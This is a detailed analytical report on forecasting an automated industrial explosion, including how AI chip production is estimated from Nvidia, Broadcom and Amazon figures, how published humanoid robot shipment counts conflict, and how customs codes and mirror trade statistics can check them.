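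The engineer calls the size of the gain a guess. The starting figure also looks low, since ASML's planned deliveries would increase the number of EUV machines by about 22% a year with human staff. But the relative gain could still be right. Speeding up 22% growth by a fifth to a third gives 26% to 29% a year, so the number of machines would double about every three years, far more slowly than the rest of Binder's economy.

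Binder doubts that chips would be the limit on growth, because they are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and investors could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry more. But a small share of capital is weak evidence, since EUV machines are also a tiny share of the world's capital and are still scarce.

Whether chip production would hold back growth depends more on how much computing power AI needs to replace a worker than on how fast ASML can expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power that matches a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight H100-class chips could replace about 130 workers, or 16 per chip. Nvidia is expected to sell the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, which could replace about 370 million workers, so chips would not limit the first few doublings. However,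 Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips would replace only 3.7 million workers, and chip production would limit growth from the start.

### Scarce machines that the tables don't show

Input-output tables treat all output from a sector as interchangeable, dollar for dollar. A sector may include both ordinary machine tools and the grinders that finish precision gears, but the model can't show a shortage of one alongside plenty of the other. Finer tables don't necessarily give lower growth rates. Binder gets a growth rate of 0.71 a year with 71 sectors and 0.79 with 398. But even the 398-sector table is too coarse to show a shortage of reducers or EUV machines.

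This is less of a problem for the long-run rate, since an economy that doubled every year for a decade would have had time to build more gear grinders. It is a serious problem for the transition, because the four-year figure assumes that no shortage of specialized machines delays it, and such shortages are now the main limit on robot and chip production.

### Demand and politics

Early on, a shortage of buyers for all these goods seems unlikely if robots are as useful as the model assumes, though today's humanoids aren't. Binder says that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Governments could also buy weapons or more factories, which don't require consumer demand.

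Binder also considers work that machines can't do. If people still had to perform one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This assumes that those workers can learn the remaining task. If it took ten years of training, labor would run short much sooner.

Governments might ban the build-out. Binder expects bans to fail because an automated economy could start almost anywhere, and a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rivals' production. The experience of Chinese chipmakers suggests that "almost anywhere" is too strong, at least at first. But export controls would slow a rival less once it could make its own machines.

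### Possible and likely

Binder's figures assume full automation, and a maximum rate also assumes that owners invest in the right industries. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Someone who reposted the interview commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair if someone uses 0.788 as a forecast. Binder accepts part of it, writing that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics.

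A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately how likely automation is by a given date. For example, someone who gives full automation of physical work a 20% chance by the end of 2028 should give at most about a 20% chance that automation will have doubled energy output by the end of 2032. The chance of a doubling by the end of 2030 would be much smaller, because two years is too short even in Binder's model.

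## Counting AI chips from company accounts

Forecasts of chip production start from a count of recent output, which most chip companies don't publish. But Nvidia reports its revenue each quarter, so Epoch AI uses that to estimate the number of chips.

### From revenue to chips

The calculation has six steps:

1. Take Nvidia's quarterly "Compute" revenue, which covers AI chips and servers but not networking. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.
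2. Remove software and cloud services, which make up 1% to 5% of it.
3. Split the rest by chip model, using what Nvidia's executives said when they presented the results.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.
5. Convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, assuming steady sales within each one.
6. Repeat the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range. The median is the estimate, and the middle 90% of the results form the interval.

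The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export controls, makes a simple example. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia sold about $12 billion of them in 2024, at roughly $12,000 each:

$12 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1 million chips

Epoch AI's price range for that year would give 800,000 to 1.2 million. Its full model, which starts from Nvidia's accounts instead, gives about 960,000. A million H20s have the rated performance of only about 150,000 H100s.

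Price is the weakest input, because Nvidia rarely publishes one.

| Chip | Price range | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 1.0 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI had to work out the B200's price from the price of a whole rack. By one estimate, a rack of 72 cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 a chip. Some of that pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately and which was 18% of its data center revenue. Subtracting the full 18% leaves $36,000 to $40,000 a chip. Because other analysts put the rack's price lower and other firms supply some of the server parts, Epoch AI widened the range to $33,000–$42,000, though it calls the last part of that widening "somewhat unprincipled".

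Splitting fiscal quarters between calendar years matters most when a new chip arrives. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025, or about 300,000 chips at $37,000 each. About 70% of that quarter fell in 2024, so about 210,000 of the chips count toward 2024. The full model gives 201,000. Both figures are probably too high, because sales of a new chip usually rise during its first quarter.

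### Testing the model against Nvidia's figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" through October, excluding China. According to small print on his slide, he counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it holds two logic dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips. Anyone who missed the small print would have overcounted by 7.6 million H100e, equal to more than a third of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of that year.

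| Through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The close match for Hopper only weakly supports the model, because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it chose its Hopper prices. Huang also said that those 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI allocates about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 a chip, that would mean 5 million chips, probably too many for Huang to have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000, it would mean 4.2 million. Some of the extra revenue may have come from server parts or from the L40, a cheaper chip that Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

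Blackwell is a better test, and the estimate for it was 15% too low. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the top of the 90% interval for a Blackwell chip is 17% to 18% above the median, so Nvidia's figure is right at the edge of the interval. Rounding can't explain the gap, since 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies and Huang said 6 million.

One possible cause is that Epoch AI assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Moving enough revenue to bring Hopper down to 4 million chips would raise Blackwell to about 2.76 million, which closes only half the gap. An average Blackwell price of about $33,000, rather than $39,000, could close all of it. That price is plausible because the model uses prices for chips in Nvidia's large systems, and standalone B200s and the less powerful B100 cost less.

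An outsider can estimate the number of chips in a generation to within about 15% if the company publishes as much as Nvidia does.

### Companies that don't report chip revenue

Google designs AI chips called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and until 2026 it kept nearly all of them for itself, so it had no chip sales to report. It buys them through Broadcom, a listed American company that handles their physical design and orders their manufacture. Epoch AI therefore counts TPUs from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was $20 billion. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of the custom processor revenue, or roughly $12 billion.

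No one publishes the price of a TPU either, so Epoch AI estimates what it costs to make. It adds up the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A seventh-generation TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a margin of 60%. Epoch AI thinks the margin could be 50% to 65%, which would put the price between $10,000 and $14,300.

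The number of TPUs also depends on which models Google bought. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e or 1 million of the v7. The difference in computing power is much smaller, because the v6e chips would provide 2.7 million H100e and the v7 chips 2.3 million. Estimates of TPU computing power are therefore safer to use than estimates of the number of chips.

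Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Together, these TPUs provide 2 million H100e of computing power, nearly as much as all the TPUs in Epoch AI's data for the first ten months of 2025.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue for its third fiscal quarter was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If 65% of that still came from custom processors, and nearly all of those were TPUs, the average price was about $13,600, which is consistent with Epoch AI's range for the v7. This check will get harder because Broadcom has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

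Amazon does not publish chip revenue or regular unit counts for Trainium, its own AI chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips and was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. On February 5, Amazon said it had 1.4 million.

Epoch AI had started from two large data centers that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, which together held about a million Trainium2 chips, and then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips were there. Its published ranges for those shares give a total of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is near the bottom. Since a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated performance, the error in Epoch's original estimate added about 700,000 H100e to the world total. Amazon's figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Amazon said that the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running,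 and the number probably describes early February rather than the end of December.

The Chinese designer Cambricon publishes unit counts, but they include small chips for devices outside data centers. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the number of small chips from their revenue and subtracts it, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips in 2025 and 25,000 in 2024. Sales of AI chips therefore grew 4.4-fold.

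### The world total

Epoch AI's first world total, published on January 8, 2026, was more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The company accounts available then ended in October or early November 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) raises the total to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

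Most uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, but those for Nvidia, which had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million, are much narrower. If the Nvidia figure is off by about 16% and the rest by 1.5-fold in the same direction, the true total is roughly 16 million at the low end or 26 million at the high end. Chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't cover would probably add less than 10%.

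Total AI computing power at the end of 2026 can only be estimated roughly, from the growth rate of sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This rate is a better basis for forecasts than Epoch AI's earlier 3.3-fold, which included a surge of roughly 6-fold in 2023. Sales in 2025 were between 10 and 13 million H100e, so sales in 2026 should be 25 to 33 million, bringing the total to 45 to 53 million by the end of the year.

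H100e measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Where the count can go wrong

| Problem | Effect on the count | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | Too many or too few chips | A designer or large buyer discloses a number |
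| Double counting | Too many chips | Owners appear to hold more chips than designers sold |
| Chips not yet installed | Too much working capacity | Data centers draw less power than the chips would need |
| Resale and smuggling | Correct world total, wrong country | A country's AI companies use more chips than it legally bought |
| Retired chips | Too many old chips | Owners sell or scrap their old servers |

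Double counting is easy because one chip can appear in several companies' accounts. Nvidia may sell it to a server maker such as Dell, which sells the server to a cloud company, which rents it to an AI developer. Nvidia also rents back some of the chips it has sold. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's total and divides it among the owners, so it doesn't count any chip twice. It then checks each large buyer's share against the buyer's capital spending. Meta's spending rose so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11% to about 13%.

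The estimate of how many chips are running depends most on the wait between sale and installation. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if that wait is three months, but only about 12 million if it is six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But the full wait can be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before they reach a data center.

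Smuggling makes national totals less reliable, but it doesn't change the world total because Nvidia has already recorded the sale. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly estimate how many chips are smuggled into mainland China.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips either, but this hardly matters for now. All the chips from 2022 and 2023 in its data add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025. Retirements would matter much more if production stopped growing.

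### If the accounts disappeared

If the American government nationalized Nvidia or classified its production, outsiders could lose access to data on its revenue, mix of models and prices all at once. The last public count would soon be out of date. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold after the accounts disappeared would make up 60% of it within a year and 84% within two.

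Accounts could also mislead even if they stayed public. Suppose Nvidia stayed on the stock market but the government became its main buyer and paid cost plus a small fee, as the US Army often did in the Second World War. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for about $37,000. If the government paid $7,000, an analyst who still divided revenue by the old price would miss four-fifths of the chips. The analyst could notice the change from Nvidia's gross margin, which would fall from about 75% to less than 10%.

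If Nvidia stopped publishing its figures, foreign suppliers would still report their sales, and listed cloud companies would still report their capital spending. AI developers also sometimes disclose how much power they use. OpenAI, for example, put its data center capacity at 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. But the power method relies on Nvidia's published mix of chips, so it would become less accurate each year without new figures. The spending method would fail if the government also took over the data centers.

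Outsiders already have to estimate Huawei's output without company accounts, and the gaps between their estimates suggest how large the errors could become. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's figure. The department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, but estimates that clearly cover the same chips can also differ twofold. For the Ascend 910B in 2024, the Financial Times reported 200,000 chips and two research firms reported 450,000.

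## Counting robots from official and industry figures

Robots are harder to count than AI chips. Nvidia's accounts cover most of the world's AI chip sales, but the largest maker of humanoids, AgiBot of Shanghai, isn't listed and doesn't publish full accounts. There is also no agreed definition of a humanoid. For the first half of 2026, published counts of humanoids run from 19,100 for the whole world to more than 40,000 for China alone.

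| Source | What it counts | How often | Reason to shade the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics (IFR) | Industrial robots installed in each country | Yearly | Robot makers and their associations supply the data |
| China's National Bureau of Statistics | Industrial robots made in China | Monthly | Firms and local officials benefit from fast growth |
| Industry alliances | Humanoids "shipped", often undefined | Irregularly, often at conferences | Members want investors and state support |
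| Research firms | Estimated shipments by maker | Yearly or half-yearly | They sell research to the industry and rely partly on makers for data |
| Listed makers | Robots sold, and sometimes built | Half-yearly or yearly | A high share price, though false accounts carry penalties |

### Industrial robots

The oldest statistics cover industrial robots, which are mostly robotic arms in factories. The IFR counted 542,000 installed worldwide in 2024, including 295,000 in China. China's statistics bureau reported that the country made 556,000 that year.

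Exports, imports and stock should make China's output and installations differ somewhat, but they can't explain most of the gap. China's reported output was larger than the number of robots installed worldwide, and Japan and Europe make a large share of those. The bureau must be including machines that the IFR leaves out, or counting some twice. The IFR counts only programmable arms with at least three axes.

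The bureau's figures are still useful for spotting a change in growth because they come out within weeks. The bureau's own growth rate is safer to use than one calculated from its yearly totals. Its published totals rose 30% from 2023 to 2024, but it reported growth of 14.2%, because the set of firms it covers changes and it adjusts the earlier year's total to match. Output doubles every 32 months at the higher rate and every 63 months at the lower one.

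### Five counts of the same half-year

Counts of humanoids differ more. The last two columns of this table show each half-year figure doubled and how the result compares with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 for 2025.

| Publisher | Coverage | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Annual multiplier | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
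| Counterpoint Research | World | over 22,000 | 2.75 | 8.2 |
| IDC | World | nearly 25,000 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 | 3.75 | 6.3 |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China | over 40,000 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

If growth continued, makers would ship about 91,000 humanoids in 2027 at the slowest of these rates and 400,000 at the fastest. Denain and Rivière's projection for 2030 is proportional to production at the end of 2027, so it could change more than fourfold depending on which count is used.

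Smart Analytics Global is a California research firm whose data Bloomberg carried, according to GDN Online (2026). Other outlets have since repeated its figure of 19,100 without naming the firm. 第一财经's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量全球占比超97%* (2026) takes it from Chinese state television, which credited only industry research. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) was still using it a week after the 40,000 figure came out. Readers who see 19,100 in all these places could mistake one estimate for several independent ones.

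The three research firms' figures for individual makers show where their totals differ. Counterpoint Research's figures come from its *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The other two firms' figures come from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

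| Maker | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| All others | 4,800 | 5,300 | 11,400 |

IDC counts the most robots of the three but the fewest from the two leading makers combined, so all its extra robots come from smaller makers. Many of these extra robots may be toys or teaching aids. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that makers have begun selling small, cheap humanoids online for children's education and companionship, and IDC's definitions include a consumer category. Counterpoint also includes wheeled robots, such as those made by China's Galbot.

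The 30,000 figure appears only in a short item, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), which names the alliance but gives no method, so the figure deserves very little weight.

The 40,000 figure has a clearer origin. It comes from a report that the Committee of 100 released at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on August 20, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The committee's chair, Zhang Feng, is also Party secretary of the council of the Chinese Institute of Electronics (钛媒体, *今年上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超4万台，全球占比提升至97%*, 2026). The committee's report cites the figure as evidence that humanoids have moved beyond small trials, so the committee had a reason to prefer a high number. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the committee did not disclose how it counted.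 An earlier report that put China's shipments for all of 2025 at 14,400 did not disclose its method either, so the ratio of the two figures is not a reliable measure of growth.

The committee's figure for those six months can be right only if small makers shipped far more robots than other estimates suggest. Counterpoint estimates that the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped about 19,400. That leaves more than 20,600 for the rest of China's industry, to which Counterpoint attributes at most about 3,000. Xinhua reports that China has over 140 humanoid makers, so the others would have had to ship an average of about 150 each, while Leju, the fifth-largest, shipped only 650.

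The committee may have counted orders. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that cumulative orders had passed 35,000 by the end of 2025, when makers had shipped nearly 18,000. The committee may instead have given a running total, since IDC's figures for 2024 to mid-2026 add up to about 46,000 worldwide, or it may have included four-legged robots. Nothing published shows which explanation, if any, is right.

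Four-legged robots aren't easy to count either. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* puts combined humanoid and quadruped shipments at nearly 53,000 in 2025, but Denain and Rivière estimate 81,000 quadrupeds alone.

### Two companies in first place

AgiBot and Unitree both claimed, with some justification, to be the world's largest humanoid maker in 2025. The research firm Omdia ranked AgiBot first with 5,168 robots. Unitree replied that it had shipped more than 5,500. 蓝字计划's *两个“世界第一”打到交易所，智元要和宇树争400亿身价* (2026) explains that Omdia counted several of AgiBot's body types, while Unitree counted only robots that walk on two legs.

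Of the roughly 5,200 robots that IDC attributes to AgiBot for 2025, only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). A forecaster looking for robots that could take over an adult's job in an existing factory might count only the full-size robots and some of the wheeled models, while someone tracking demand for motors and gears would count them all.

The totals for 2025 also differ. *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) gives Omdia's total as 13,000. IDC's was about 18,000. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives Morgan Stanley's range as 13,000 to 16,000. Mixing sources therefore makes the growth rate even less certain. Comparing the committee's 40,000 with Omdia's 13,000 gives a doubling time of 4.6 months, while Smart Analytics Global's 19,100 and IDC's 18,000 give 11 months.

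Using one firm's figures throughout removes most of this spread. IDC's growth rates imply that makers shipped about 4,700 humanoids in the first half of 2025, 13,300 in the second half and 25,000 in the first half of 2026. Between the last two periods, shipments grew 1.9-fold, which is a doubling time of 6.6 months. Counterpoint's figures imply a doubling time of 5.7 months.

If we instead double each firm's shipments for the first half of 2026 and compare the result with its 2025 total, we get a doubling time of slightly more than eight months for both firms. The true doubling time is probably shorter, because this calculation leaves out any growth in shipments in the second half of the year.

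### What makers' accounts add

Company filings give separate figures for robots built, shipped and sold, which press releases conflate. 廖 reports from Unitree's listing prospectus that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold. Customers had not yet accepted some of the shipped robots by the end of the year. 何 (2026), in *宇树人形机器人下线1.8万台，但上半年被智元反超*, says Unitree built 6,500 that year. The prospectus is the better source, because a company can face penalties for false statements in it.

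Running totals are easy to misuse. On August 12, 2026, Unitree announced that it had built about 18,000 two-legged robots in total. 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技人形机器人累计下线约18000台，2026上半年全球市占率31%* (2026) subtracts May's total of 11,000 and concludes that Unitree built 7,000 in about three months. But the 11,000 covers only one model, the G1, so the difference also includes every two-legged robot of other models that Unitree had ever built.

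It is better to subtract earlier years' production, which was 5,716 robots in 2025 and up to 3,000 before then (roughly IDC's world total for 2024). That leaves 9,300 to 12,300 built between January and mid-August. If output was doubling every six months, about three-quarters of these, or 6,900 to 9,100, were built in the first half of the year. This is close to or above all three research firms' estimates of Unitree's shipments. Some of the robots were probably still in Unitree's warehouses, since 甲子光年's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026) reports that the company's inventories grew 82% in those six months. Inventories also include parts and quadrupeds, so the increase doesn't show how many of these robots were in storage.

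AgiBot's announcements allow a similar check. According to 凤凰网科技, it finished its 5,000th robot on December 8, 2025, its 10,000th on March 30, 2026 and its 15,000th on June 28. It therefore built between 9,000 and 10,000 robots of all types in the first half of 2026. Shipments of 8,400 or 8,600 are comfortably below that output. Counterpoint's 9,700 would mean that AgiBot shipped almost every robot it made and nearly all of them counted as humanoids.

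UBTech's sales figure is the best test of Counterpoint's and Smart Analytics Global's estimates, because the company published it after they published theirs. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint's market share for UBTech implies about 970, while Smart Analytics Global's implies about 760.

UBTech's figures also show how misleading a yearly growth rate can be. Its interim results show unit sales up 1,947% on the first half of 2025, from about 45 robots to about 920. But UBTech sold 1,079 robots in the whole of 2025, so it must have sold about 1,034 in the second half. Sales therefore fell by 11% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. UBTech had also said that it could make more than 6,000 robots a year by the end of 2025, over three times its annual sales rate in the following six months.

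Dividing revenue by price is much less reliable for humanoids than for Nvidia's chips. According to Koetsier, the average price in IDC's data fell from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later. But IDC's revenue and shipments for the whole of 2025 imply an average of about $24,000. The average changes mainly with the mix of large and small robots, so an analyst who used last year's price could badly misestimate shipments.

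### Parts

Gear supply can be used to check robot counts without relying on robot makers. At Denain and Rivière's figure of 12 strain wave gears per robot, the committee's 40,000 humanoids would have needed 480,000 gears. The Chinese gear makers Laifual and Leaderdrive could have supplied about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, counting Laifual's actual shipments and half of Leaderdrive's yearly capacity. The committee's robots would have used 86% of that supply, and Smart Analytics Global's 19,100 robots would have used 41%, though both gear makers also sell to makers of industrial arms.

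This is evidence against 40,000 humanoids with the usual set of joints, but it doesn't rule out 40,000 machines of some kind. A small educational robot may contain no strain wave gears, and Unitree makes most of its core parts itself. Even 41% is high, which suggests that many robots in the lower counts also have fewer than 12 such gears.

Counts of other parts are less informative. 中财网 reports that the Chinese supplier Everwin Precision delivered 860,000 humanoid parts in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. This suggests that the yearly rate at least doubled, but so does every count in the table.

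### Who bought the robots

Robots sold to investors or state bodies belong in a count of production, but these sales are weak evidence of whether anyone would buy the robots for the work they do. 蓝字计划, citing the magazine Caijing, reports that governments and state-owned firms are the main buyers of humanoids in China and that some of AgiBot's investors and business partners also buy its robots. Unitree's sales are less concentrated, and its largest customer accounts for only 3.54% of its revenue.

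Unpaid bills can be a sign of weak demand. At the end of June 2026, UBTech's customers owed it 1.68 billion yuan, more than its entire revenue for the half-year. Unitree's customers owed it 120 million yuan, about a tenth of its half-year revenue.

Research firms disagree about what buyers use the robots for. Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% of shipments in industrial and commercial uses. IDC puts 69% in research and education, performances, and government data centers, where people use robots to record training data for AI models. Counterpoint gives a similar share to entertainment, research and data production, and only 18% to manufacturing and logistics. Smart Analytics Global may be counting paid performances and data collection as commercial. If it isn't, its figure conflicts with the other two, and UBTech's small sales make it hard to believe that factories were already the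 main market.

A rise in robot orders from government data centers could be an early sign of state urgency, because the state would be buying robots before they are worth their cost.

China's share of the world total also depends on whether robots are counted by maker or by buyer. According to IDC, Chinese makers accounted for 95% of shipments and Chinese buyers for 78%, or just over 19,000 robots. The buyers' figure is closer to what China could add to its own installed stock.

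### Settling on a range

A forecaster can combine these checks in five steps:

1. Fix the definition. State whether it includes wheeled robots, small consumer models and quadrupeds, and whether it counts robots built, shipped or sold. Leave out orders.
2. Add up the makers, using filings where they exist and research firms' estimates elsewhere. For the first half of 2026, the five largest shipped between 15,800 and 19,400 humanoids, including wheeled ones.
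3. Add the smaller makers. Smart Analytics Global's shares imply about 2,500 more, and Counterpoint's about 3,100. IDC's total leaves room for 8,700, probably including many small consumer models.
4. Compare the result with sales of reducers, allowing for robots that use few of them and makers that produce their own. Treat any count that needs most of the gear makers' output as doubtful.
5. Find out who bought the robots, and keep sales to states, investors and partners as a separate line instead of deleting them.

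This gives roughly 18,000 to 23,000 humanoids for the half-year without most of the small consumer models, and up to 28,000 with them. Comparing figures from the same firm gives a doubling time of about six to eight months, while comparing every published count with the same 16,000 gives five to ten months.

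## Checking a build-out from outside: trade records, satellite images, power use and serial numbers

Nearly all the counts so far depend on figures that companies or officials chose to publish. A government that treated chip or robot production as an emergency could classify those figures, or release only the ones that suited it. Outsiders could still check production using its trading partners' customs records, satellite images of its largest sites, and the serial numbers on its products.

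### Customs codes

Customs offices file every shipment under a numerical code. Nearly all countries take the first six digits from an international list called the Harmonized System and can add more digits of their own. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, uses most of the codes below to track trade in digital goods.

| Code | Goods | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 8486 | Chip-making machines | Early sign of new chip plants |
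| 8542 | Integrated circuits | Loose processors and memory |
| 8471 | Computers | Finished AI servers |
| 8473 | Computer parts | Cards that carry AI chips |
| 8479.50 | Industrial robots | General-purpose robotic arms |
| 8428.70 | Industrial robots for lifting and handling | Loading and stacking robots |

The same AI chip can cross one border as an integrated circuit, the next on a card and a third inside a server, with a different customs code each time. An analyst who tracks only code 8542, which covers integrated circuits, would miss most of the finished product, but adding up all three codes across several countries could mean counting the same chip three times.

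The codes also change, and JETRO warns that data for some goods are not comparable before and after the 2022 revision. The next revision adds 428 subheadings and deletes 172, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. In Denain and Rivière's scenario the emergency starts at the end of 2027, so some trade data could stop being comparable with earlier years just when analysts most need them.

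### Whether humanoids have a code

The Harmonized System has no separate code for humanoids, so in the United States they go under 8479.89.9599, a residual code for machines that fit nowhere else in their chapter. U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied that code to two humanoids and two robot dogs made by AgiBot in *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (2025), after the electric carmaker Faraday Future asked about them. American imports under the code could rise without anyone being able to tell whether robots were the cause.

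The customs codes for industrial robots don't solve this problem. U.S. Customs and Border Protection would not classify even a robot that unloads goods in warehouses under one of these codes, 8428.70, because its makers had not designed it for intensive production work in industrial settings.

On January 1, 2026, China created tariff code 8479.8970 for "intelligent bionic robots". According to Yicai Global's *China to Add New Robot Tariff Categories to Boost High-Tech Trade*, the change should make trade data more accurate. But the legal definition, which CTILS gives in English, covers robots that imitate humans or animals, including insects, birds and fish, so robot dogs also fall under the code.

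China exported more than 10,000 robots under this trade code in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *China's electric vehicle exports rise 68.7% in H1 2026* (2026). Anyone who mistook that total for a count of humanoids would conclude that China exported over half of the 19,100 humanoids that GDN Online reports were shipped worldwide.

The value of the exports helps to separate them. China Daily's *Zhejiang accounts for about 60% of China's intelligent bionic robot exports* (2026) puts the province's exports at 430 million yuan, or $63.5 million:

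$63.5 million ÷ 0.6 ≈ $106 million for all of China

$106 million ÷ 10,000 robots ≈ $10,600 each, at most

The average humanoid in IDC's data cost just under $30,000, and the cheapest robot dogs cost about $1,600. If exported humanoids sold for IDC's average and every other robot for $1,600, humanoids made up about a third of the shipments. A higher price for the dogs would lower that share.

Subtracting Chinese purchases from Chinese makers' shipments in IDC's figures leaves roughly 4,300 humanoids for foreign buyers. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $129 million, more than the total value of bionic robots in the customs data. The gap could exist because Chinese makers export mostly small, cheap humanoids, or because they declare a lower price when they ship to their own foreign subsidiaries. IDC's count could also be too high.

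### A mirror-statistics example

A government can falsify its own import figures, but it would need another government's help to falsify the matching export figures. Analysts therefore compare the two, a method called mirror statistics. Japan's exports of chip-making machines to China are a good test, because Japan is China's largest foreign supplier of these machines.

The Japanese data come from the Ministry of Finance's *Value of Exports and Imports 2025 (Calendar Year)* (2026), converted here at 149.6 yen to the dollar. The other side's data come from China Economic Review's *Japan's chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics*.

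| 2025 | Japan's exports to China | China's imports from Japan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | $12.8 billion | $14.0 billion | 1.10 |
| Change on 2024 | −12% in yen | −2% in dollars | |
| Integrated circuits | $6.2 billion | $28.7 billion | 4.7 |
| Change on 2024 | −3% in yen | +48% in dollars | |

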